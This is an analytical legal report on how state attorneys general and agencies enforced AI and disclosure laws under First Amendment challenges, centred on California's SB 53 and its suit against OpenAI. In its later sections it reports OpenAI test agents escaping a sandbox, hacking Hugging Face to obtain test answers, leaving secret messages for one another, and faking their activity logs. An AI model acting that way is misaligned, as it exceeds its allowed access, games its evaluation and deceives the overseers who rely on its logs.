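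Judge Jed Rakoff granted her motion to dismiss on October 8, 2025, and denied the retailers' motion for an injunction, according to Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025). He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and found that the label reasonably serves the state's interest in helping consumers understand how sellers set prices, according to Dabo's *Court rejects retailers’ bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (2025). The retailers lost even though a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Rakoff dismissed the case with prejudice, which means the retailers cannot file the same claim again.

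The dispute took 98 days. If James had feared a ruling on the merits, she could have left the case pending under the stay, but she asked for a decision almost immediately. Her agreement to wait therefore looks more like a trade in which the retailers did not need an emergency order and she did not have to defend the law in a hurried hearing. Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists no coverage after the dismissal, which suggests, but does not prove, that the retailers did not appeal. Once Rakoff had ruled, James was free to enforce the label and had a favorable opinion to cite, although it does not bind other judges.

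A later ruling shows the limits of New York's advantage. In August 2026 the Second Circuit unanimously struck down a New York City law that required DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats to give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026) reported that the judges objected because the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not simply about their own services. The RAISE Act requires developers to disclose information about their own models and practices, so it is closer to the pricing label than to the delivery-app law.

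Restrictions on pricing are also harder to defend than labels. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni blocked part of a state law that barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and called the decision a "close call", according to *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026). New York's legislature had already moved from labels to restrictions in June, when it sent the governor a bill to ban the use of consumer data to set individual prices for some products, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*.

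### California's climate disclosure laws

Governor Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws on October 7, 2023. SB 253 applies to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California. They must report the greenhouse gases they emit directly (Scope 1), those from the electricity and heat they buy (Scope 2) and, from 2027, those of their suppliers, customers and other third parties (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report publicly every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

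The enforcer is the California Air Resources Board (CARB), an agency whose members are mostly appointed by the governor. That makes it an imperfect model for Rob Bonta, who is elected and was only one of several defendants in the suit. CARB writes rules and can move some deadlines itself. Bonta cannot change the dates in SB 53, but he can quietly decide which violations to pursue. New York's new AI office, which can also write rules, will be more like CARB.

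The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024. Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law on August 13, 2025, because he considered the reports commercial speech. The groups appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* (2025) argues that the laws compel noncommercial speech and fail strict scrutiny. The groups asked the Supreme Court for an emergency order on November 10, with the first SB 261 reports due on January 1, 2026.

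On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 until it could decide the appeal but left SB 253 in effect. Its one-page order gave no reasons, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The business groups then withdrew their request to the Supreme Court, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) notes.

The injunction protected only the groups that had sued and their members. On December 1, however, CARB announced in an enforcement advisory, *Climate-Related Financial Risk Reporting (SB 261)* (2025), that "in light of the Court's order" it would not enforce the January deadline against covered companies. Crowell & Moring's *CARB Delays Enforcement of California’s Climate-Related Financial Risk Report Law (SB 261)* notes that this applied to every company subject to the law. CARB promised more information, including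 a new date if appropriate, after the appeal. In the meantime, it opened a public docket for companies that wanted to report voluntarily, according to Ropes & Gray's *CARB Confirms Nonenforcement of SB 261 Deadline*.

CARB chose a wider pause than the law required. Legal risk may explain this choice, since the Ninth Circuit probably would not have blocked SB 261 if it thought the state was likely to win. Practical problems could also explain it. CARB might not have known which of 2,675 companies belonged to a plaintiff group, and a company outside the groups could have joined one to gain protection. Penalizing only non-members would also have looked arbitrary. These problems would be much smaller under SB 53, which covers only a few developers.

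The advisory also gives states reason to be less reassured by *Trump v. CASA*, which generally limits injunctions to the plaintiffs. An attorney general who loses to one AI developer may still be able to enforce the law against the others but choose not to.

No court had blocked SB 253, and CARB kept preparing to collect emissions reports while the appeal was pending. It moved the first deadline from June 30, 2026 to August 10, and on June 24 moved it again to November 10, according to Davis Polk's *CARB defers initial SB 253 reporting deadline* (2026) and Dechert. The second delay was for administrative reasons. ESG Today's *California Pushes Back Deadline for First Corporate Climate Reports to November* reports that CARB had withdrawn its regulations from the state office that approves them so that it could make limited changes and take public comment.

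CARB was lenient about the first reports. According to the National Law Review, companies could submit figures they had already prepared for another purpose, without an outside check. This made compliance cheaper and gave companies less to complain about in court, but new reporting programs often start this way. CARB could have postponed the reports until after the Ninth Circuit ruled, but it set a fixed date.

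#### The November 2026 ruling

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on November 9, 2026, one day before the emissions reports were due. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for a divided panel. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describe an opinion that distinguished the laws' requirements to disclose facts from their requirements to disclose judgments.

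The majority let California require reports of a company's own emissions. It classified these reports as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's operations and help investors judge risk. It applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test would have been enough. The state had evidence that the law would work, including studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. But the majority rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies routinely mislead anyone when they talk about climate change.

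The majority thought the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the First Amendment. A company would have to describe what its suppliers and customers do, often from industry averages, and the majority considered this too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and said California could have relied on voluntary reports or produced its own estimates instead. The panel left the trial court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without Scope 3. If it can't, California could also lose the emissions reports that the panel upheld.

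SB 261 fared worst, with Nguyen writing that it requires "subjective ideological assessments". To comply, a company has to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The majority found that California could pursue its goals by encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

The disclosures required by SB 261 resemble a safety framework more closely than those at issue in X's case or the Design Code case. A company must describe uncertain future harm and explain how it plans to respond. A developer could now argue that setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities involves the same mixture of prediction and value judgment, and federal trial judges in California would have to take the comparison seriously. The ruling increases the legal risk to SB 53's duty to publish a framework, which was already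 the law's most vulnerable part.

California can still distinguish the two laws. SB 261 requires a company to report how outside events might hurt it, while SB 53 requires a developer to report how its own product might hurt other people and what it does about that risk. Much of an SB 53 framework also describes current practice, such as who runs a test and who can see the model's weights. California could also argue that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, but this argument is weaker because the statute still prescribes ten topics.

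The suggestion that California regulate emissions directly is awkward for SB 53, whose supporters preferred disclosure partly because they thought it was too early to set safety limits on AI. A judge who followed the climate ruling might answer that limits would raise fewer First Amendment problems. California also has no evidence comparable to the emissions studies to show that publishing frameworks makes AI safer, though the law is less than a year old.

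The ruling helps the state defend requirements for plainer, factual disclosures. A model's test scores, like a factory's emissions, are facts about the company's own operations. Most of the topics covered by AB 2013, the training-data law, are also facts of this kind. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal over that law nine days after the ruling.

As of November 17, SB 261 was still on hold, according to WilmerHale, which expected further review because the panel had split.

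### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, went beyond disclosure by requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It also required developers to publish statements about how they managed that risk, a duty somewhat similar to SB 53's. Only the attorney general, Phil Weiser, could enforce the law.

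Polis voiced concerns about the law's effect on the state's AI industry when he approved it, according to HR Dive. Before anyone sued, legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, because they could not agree on how to amend it.

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened the speech of people who use AI. Its broadest theory was that developing a model is an "expressive act", as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported, so a state that makes a developer change training data or instructions changes what the developer expresses. The viewpoint claim relied on the act's more favorable treatment of discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.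 xAI also called key terms vague and raised claims about interstate commerce and equal protection. The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side, and in July, after Colorado had repealed the act, a federal proposal still singled it out, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Later in April, Weiser joined xAI in a motion to suspend the case's deadlines. The motion, which StateScoop quotes, said he did not intend to enforce the act, or any law replacing it, until he had finished writing rules. It cited the possibility that the legislature would soon replace the act.

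On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung turned the agreement into a court order. The order protects companies from penalties and investigation for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). It records Weiser's choice, and Chung issued it without finding that xAI was likely to win.

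Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI Act on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser had scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for October 26 and that enforcement was still suspended that month.

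It is hard to know how much the First Amendment contributed to this. Before the agreement, Jenner & Block noted that Weiser was "already skeptical of the Act" and predicted that he might decline to enforce it. An attorney general who dislikes a law and expects its repeal within weeks has little reason to defend it, even if its constitutional position is strong. The suit may have added to the pressure on legislators, but they had been trying to rewrite the act long before xAI filed.

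Weiser conceded more than the coming repeal required. He promised to hold off on enforcing a replacement law before its final text existed, and he agreed to protection from investigation as well as from penalties. If the rulemaking runs past January 1, his promise could delay enforcement of the new law too. The promise is easier to explain as a concession to get an urgent lawsuit suspended than as a judgment about the replacement's chances in court.

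Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded differently when xAI sued him on July 27, 2026 over a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI asked for a temporary order unless Minnesota disclaimed enforcement. Ellison could have avoided a dispute over the order by agreeing to wait, but he opposed the request. The ban took effect on August 1, and in September the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

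Of the three attorneys general whom xAI sued, only the one who expected his legislature to replace the law agreed to suspend enforcement. California opposed xAI's request for an injunction against AB 2013. Ellison did not agree to suspend enforcement either, but he was defending a ban on an abusive product rather than a disclosure law, and few politicians would want to suspend such a ban.

### How long each pause lasted, and who chose it

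The table measures each delay from the date the law was originally due to take effect, or its first reports were originally due, to early December 2026. For SB 253, it uses the June 30 deadline that CARB later moved.

| Law | Who paused it | Period of the pause | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York pricing label | The attorney general, probably by agreement with the retailers | Summer 2025 to October 8, 2025 | About three months |
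| SB 261, for members of the groups that sued | The Ninth Circuit | From November 18, 2025 | Eleven months and continuing |
| SB 261, for other companies | CARB alone, after the court's order | From December 1, 2025 | Eleven months and continuing |
| SB 253, first emissions reports | CARB alone, mainly to finish its rules | June 30 to November 10, 2026 | Just over four months |
| Colorado AI Act | The attorney general and xAI, by an agreement that a judge made an order | From April 27, 2026 | None from the pause itself, because the legislature replaced the act before it took effect |

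An adverse court order, rather than the risk of one, caused the longest delay. CARB faced that risk in the climate case for 22 months without suspending either law, then suspended SB 261 for everyone within two weeks of the order. It also collected the first emissions reports under SB 253 while the whole law was still being challenged.

Of the three laws, SB 261 best supports the caution hypothesis, but only for the companies that the injunction did not cover. CARB could have enforced the law against them but chose not to, citing the litigation. Because the agency was following a signal from the court that would decide the case, its choice is weak evidence of how an attorney general would act when no court has ruled against the law.

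New York's pause supports a milder claim, that an attorney general will wait a few months when a ruling is near. As the earlier calculation showed, waiting can be sensible even for an attorney general who expects to win. Colorado supports the hypothesis least. Its attorney general openly promised not to enforce the law, but the expected repeal explains that promise at least as well as the First Amendment does.

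None of these enforcers is known to have set aside a strong case against a particular company. They were deciding when a law should take effect, usually after someone had already sued. Bonta's position under SB 53 is different because no developer has sued to block the law and he has not agreed to wait, so any delay in bringing a first case is his own choice.

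## What California's attorney general did with the first frontier AI complaints

In 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta had two public occasions to use SB 53 against OpenAI. In February a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required, and Bonta took no public action. In July OpenAI's test agents hacked another company. Bonta sued over the hack in November, but the statutes cited on the front of his complaint are much older than SB 53.

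### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law with the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars.

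The accusation concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, a first for the company. The Midas Project argued that the framework required such a model to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving the people who oversee it, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which the company did not believe it could do. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied.

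Bonta does not appear to have announced an investigation or a lawsuit over this allegation. His silence doesn't show that he rejected it, since prosecutors often decline to confirm investigations.

Fear of a First Amendment loss is a poor explanation for his inaction. The Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework, so a penalty would punish what the company did, not what it refused to publish. The claim was weak for a more ordinary reason, which is that a judge would have had to decide what an unclear passage in OpenAI's policy meant, and then whether the model could work independently for long enough to trigger it. OpenAI wrote the passage, so a judge might hold the ambiguity against it. But judges are reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and nobody had reported any harm from the release. Even an attorney general with no constitutional worries might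 have waited for a better case.

The dispute reveals a problem with enforcing this duty. If a developer can resolve every ambiguity in its own favor after a release, it has a reason to write its framework vaguely. The state could contest the developer's reading only by asking a court to interpret the framework, which nobody has yet done.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

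California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, concluded that the law did not require a report of the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

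*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reached a similar but less certain conclusion from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or catastrophic damage, and the intrusion had caused no harm of that kind. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but it has further conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion met all of them.

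They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to meet. Little money was lost and nobody was hurt, so they considered the event far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the statute addresses.

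Some of the missing evidence came out in late August, after Snow testified, when two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. The researchers found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a developer than just escaping a test environment does. The investigation covered only 18 days, and the researchers had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

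The last condition is catastrophic risk, which California officials have described very differently. Snow put the intrusion below the threshold. In his complaint, Bonta raised the prospect of rogue agents interfering with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", according to NPR coverage cited in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). If the intrusion did show that danger, it arguably met this condition too.

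A suit for failing to report would still have been unattractive. OpenAI would have quoted Snow in its first filing. The law also requires only a short report, and OpenAI had already published an account of what happened. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their attorneys general would face the same difficulty with a similar incident.

The gap comes from the statute rather than its enforcement. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion.

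"It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing. She chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which reviewed the bill. If she could not tell, the lack of penalty cases may be partly due to how little the state knows about compliance.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He said then that he was also watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report. SB 53 was not on that list, though "consumer protection" is broad enough to include it. Shopifreaks also noted that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's corporate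 restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that committed the company to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model.

Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was continuing to monitor the whole industry's compliance with California law. At a business conference that week, he called the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" and "all hands on deck", according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

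OpenAI gave the attorney general little information. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state later alleged that the company had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI does not appear to have asked a court to narrow the subpoenas, although the Supreme Court's ruling in *First Choice* might have helped if the company could show that they burdened its speech.

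Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, about ten weeks after he announced the investigation and 47 days after the subpoena. That is fast for a case against a company of this size, so reluctance to sue a frontier developer does not explain his choice of claims.

### What the complaint alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section that lets public officials abate, or end, a public nuisance.

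The state's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, removed protections that its public models have, and for several weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

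The second part of the case concerns OpenAI's assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), those policies included the Preparedness Framework, and the state accuses OpenAI of never setting up the continuous monitoring the framework called for.

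These allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53's duties to follow the published framework and to make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those two duties are among the easiest in the law to defend in court. The allegation about monitoring is the same kind that the Midas Project made in February, but this time an actual attack shows why the broken promise mattered.

The state wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, disgorgement of profits and civil penalties. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

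That statement does not mention the First Amendment, but OpenAI could still raise it in court. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### Does the case use SB 53 at all?

The state does not seem to be seeking the penalty set by SB 53. Headwaters Wire reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, and the caption does not list SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) and the other press accounts also describe the suit as a case about unfair competition and public nuisance.

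A claim that OpenAI's practices were "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law could still rest on an alleged violation of SB 53. The caption does not settle whether Bonta is making such a claim, because a complaint may identify the underlying violation only in its body. If he is, he has accepted the risk that the caution hypothesis predicts he would avoid.

### What the older laws offered

Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws whatever he thought of SB 53's chances, the most important being the remedies a court can order. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, while Bonta wanted to change how OpenAI tests its models. Under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can prohibit a practice, and under nuisance law a judge can also make a defendant pay to remove a danger it created. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to fund the removal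 of lead paint from older homes, decades after they had promoted the paint. If Bonta won on nuisance, a judge could conceivably require OpenAI to rebuild its test environments under supervision.

Deception is also easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law. The state has to show only that people were likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. SB 53's good-faith exemption, by contrast, would invite a long argument about what OpenAI's managers believed. A claim of unfairness under the Unfair Competition Law does not require a false statement.

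The size of the penalties is a less convincing reason. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the older law allows up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum under the older law would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 in all. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost up to $80 million, although a judge might count one missing monitoring system as a single violation.

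Still, the older law's small penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed a $1,250 penalty for each misleading communication under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint against OpenAI describes roughly 17,600 actions by the attacking agents. At $2,500 each, the penalties would total $44 million per defendant. Counting every Californian who read a misleading safety statement could produce a larger figure, though the state would have to persuade a judge that this method was sensible.

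Bonta's lawyers also know the older statute well. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed against Hyundai and Kia, relies on the Unfair Competition Law too, along with the false advertising law. The office has decades of precedent on how to plead such a case and how judges calculate the penalty, but none for SB 53.

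Nonprofits had made the same choice four days before Bonta sued, when they filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI and four other developers. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general whose subpoena led to *First Choice*. But private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalty, so their choice does little to explain Bonta's.

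### Florida as a check

Florida, which has no frontier AI law to protect, is a better comparison. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially minors. His office alleged in the complaint that children had become addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect their data.

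Four of Florida's ten counts concern deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Two are for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), along with damages, disgorgement and an injunction.

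Bonta's two main claims, unfair business practices and public nuisance, are both on that list. Uthmeier cannot have chosen them to protect a transparency law, because Florida does not have one. An attorney general who was not worried about protecting such a law might therefore have filed a complaint much like California's.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. None has a frontier AI transparency law either. According to Boone, their complaints allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults with dangerous advice. The complaints add less to the comparison than their number suggests, because the states share outside lawyers and large parts of the text are identical.

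Florida's example shows that an attorney general would naturally use older law in a case like this, but not why one who also had a new law would leave it out. Uthmeier's 2025 suit against Snap is more useful on that question, because he combined a new statute with an older one while NetChoice was still challenging the new one. If Bonta has not relied on SB 53, either he was more cautious than Uthmeier or his new statute fit his case less well.

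### Why leave SB 53 out?

Better remedies, easier proof and long practice explain why Bonta used the older laws, but not why he would leave out SB 53. The act keeps existing remedies in place, so he could have sued under all three laws at once and sought up to $1 million more for each SB 53 violation.

The most likely explanation is that SB 53 fits these facts less well than it first seems to. Its narrow definition of a critical safety incident rules out only a claim for failing to report. But the complaint's allegations resemble breaches of other duties, which also depend on the law's high threshold for "catastrophic risk". OpenAI would argue that its assurances about secure test environments concerned ordinary computer security, and that agents stealing test answers from Hugging Face fell far below that threshold. Bonta could reply that a model capable of escaping and attacking a company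 without instructions is exactly what legislators had in mind. He might win that argument, but he does not need to make it to bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

Missing evidence may be another reason. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state needs internal records showing what monitoring the company had and when managers learned that it was failing. According to the complaint, OpenAI would not hand over records of this kind. The February dispute had also shown that the company could easily offer a narrower reading of its own policy.

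Bonta could still have been influenced in part by concern about a constitutional challenge. A week before he sued, the Ninth Circuit had ruled against California's law on climate-risk reports, and two days after he sued, the same court was due to hear xAI's challenge to AB 2013. It was an awkward time to give a large developer a reason to challenge SB 53. The timing is only suggestive, because Bonta's lawyers had probably drafted most of the complaint before the climate ruling.

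Bonta's use of nuisance law fits the caution hypothesis, even though the nuisance claim is risky. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance case against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, and a California judge might decide that an attack on one company did not harm the public at large. Bonta accepted that risk, so he is not avoiding every claim he might lose. But California would keep all its statutes if he lost on nuisance, whereas a loss on SB 53 could free every developer from a duty.

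The earlier calculation can be adapted to an attorney general who is suing under the older laws anyway and is deciding whether to add a claim under the new one. Suppose a ruling against the new law would again do 20 units of harm, but the extra claim would add only 1 unit of benefit to what the older laws can already achieve. If *p* is the chance that the new law survives, the claim is worth adding only if *p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 20/21, or about 0.95. An attorney general who is 90 percent sure that the law is valid would leave the claim out. An attorney general with strong older laws therefore gives up less by being cautious, and the two explanations can both be true.

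Bonta's choice of defendant points the other way. OpenAI had publicly asked California to extend SB 53 after the intrusion, and in February it had answered the Midas Project by insisting that it complied, without questioning the law. Challenging SB 53 after that would have been embarrassing. A company facing large penalties may well do so anyway, but few if any frontier developers were less likely to argue that the law is unconstitutional.

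The poor fit between SB 53 and the facts seems the strongest of these explanations. It accounts for both the reporting decision in August and the choice of claims in November, and it would have troubled even an attorney general who was certain that the law was valid. Caution about the First Amendment is a plausible additional reason, but it isn't needed to explain what Bonta did.

### What officials have said

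No California official appears to have given First Amendment risk as a reason for not using SB 53. Bonta has explained at some length why he sued OpenAI. At his press conference he compared AI to cars and toys and said companies should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to Barmann. In his newsletter six days later he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). These reasons don't explain why he picked particular statutes.

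As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sued any developer for the penalty in SB 53 itself. He could still add that claim to the OpenAI case, because California lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without the court's permission before the defendant responds, and judges usually allow later amendments too. If he adds it after the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013, the timing would suggest that he had been waiting for the ruling, though documents OpenAI hands over in the meantime could also have prompted the change.
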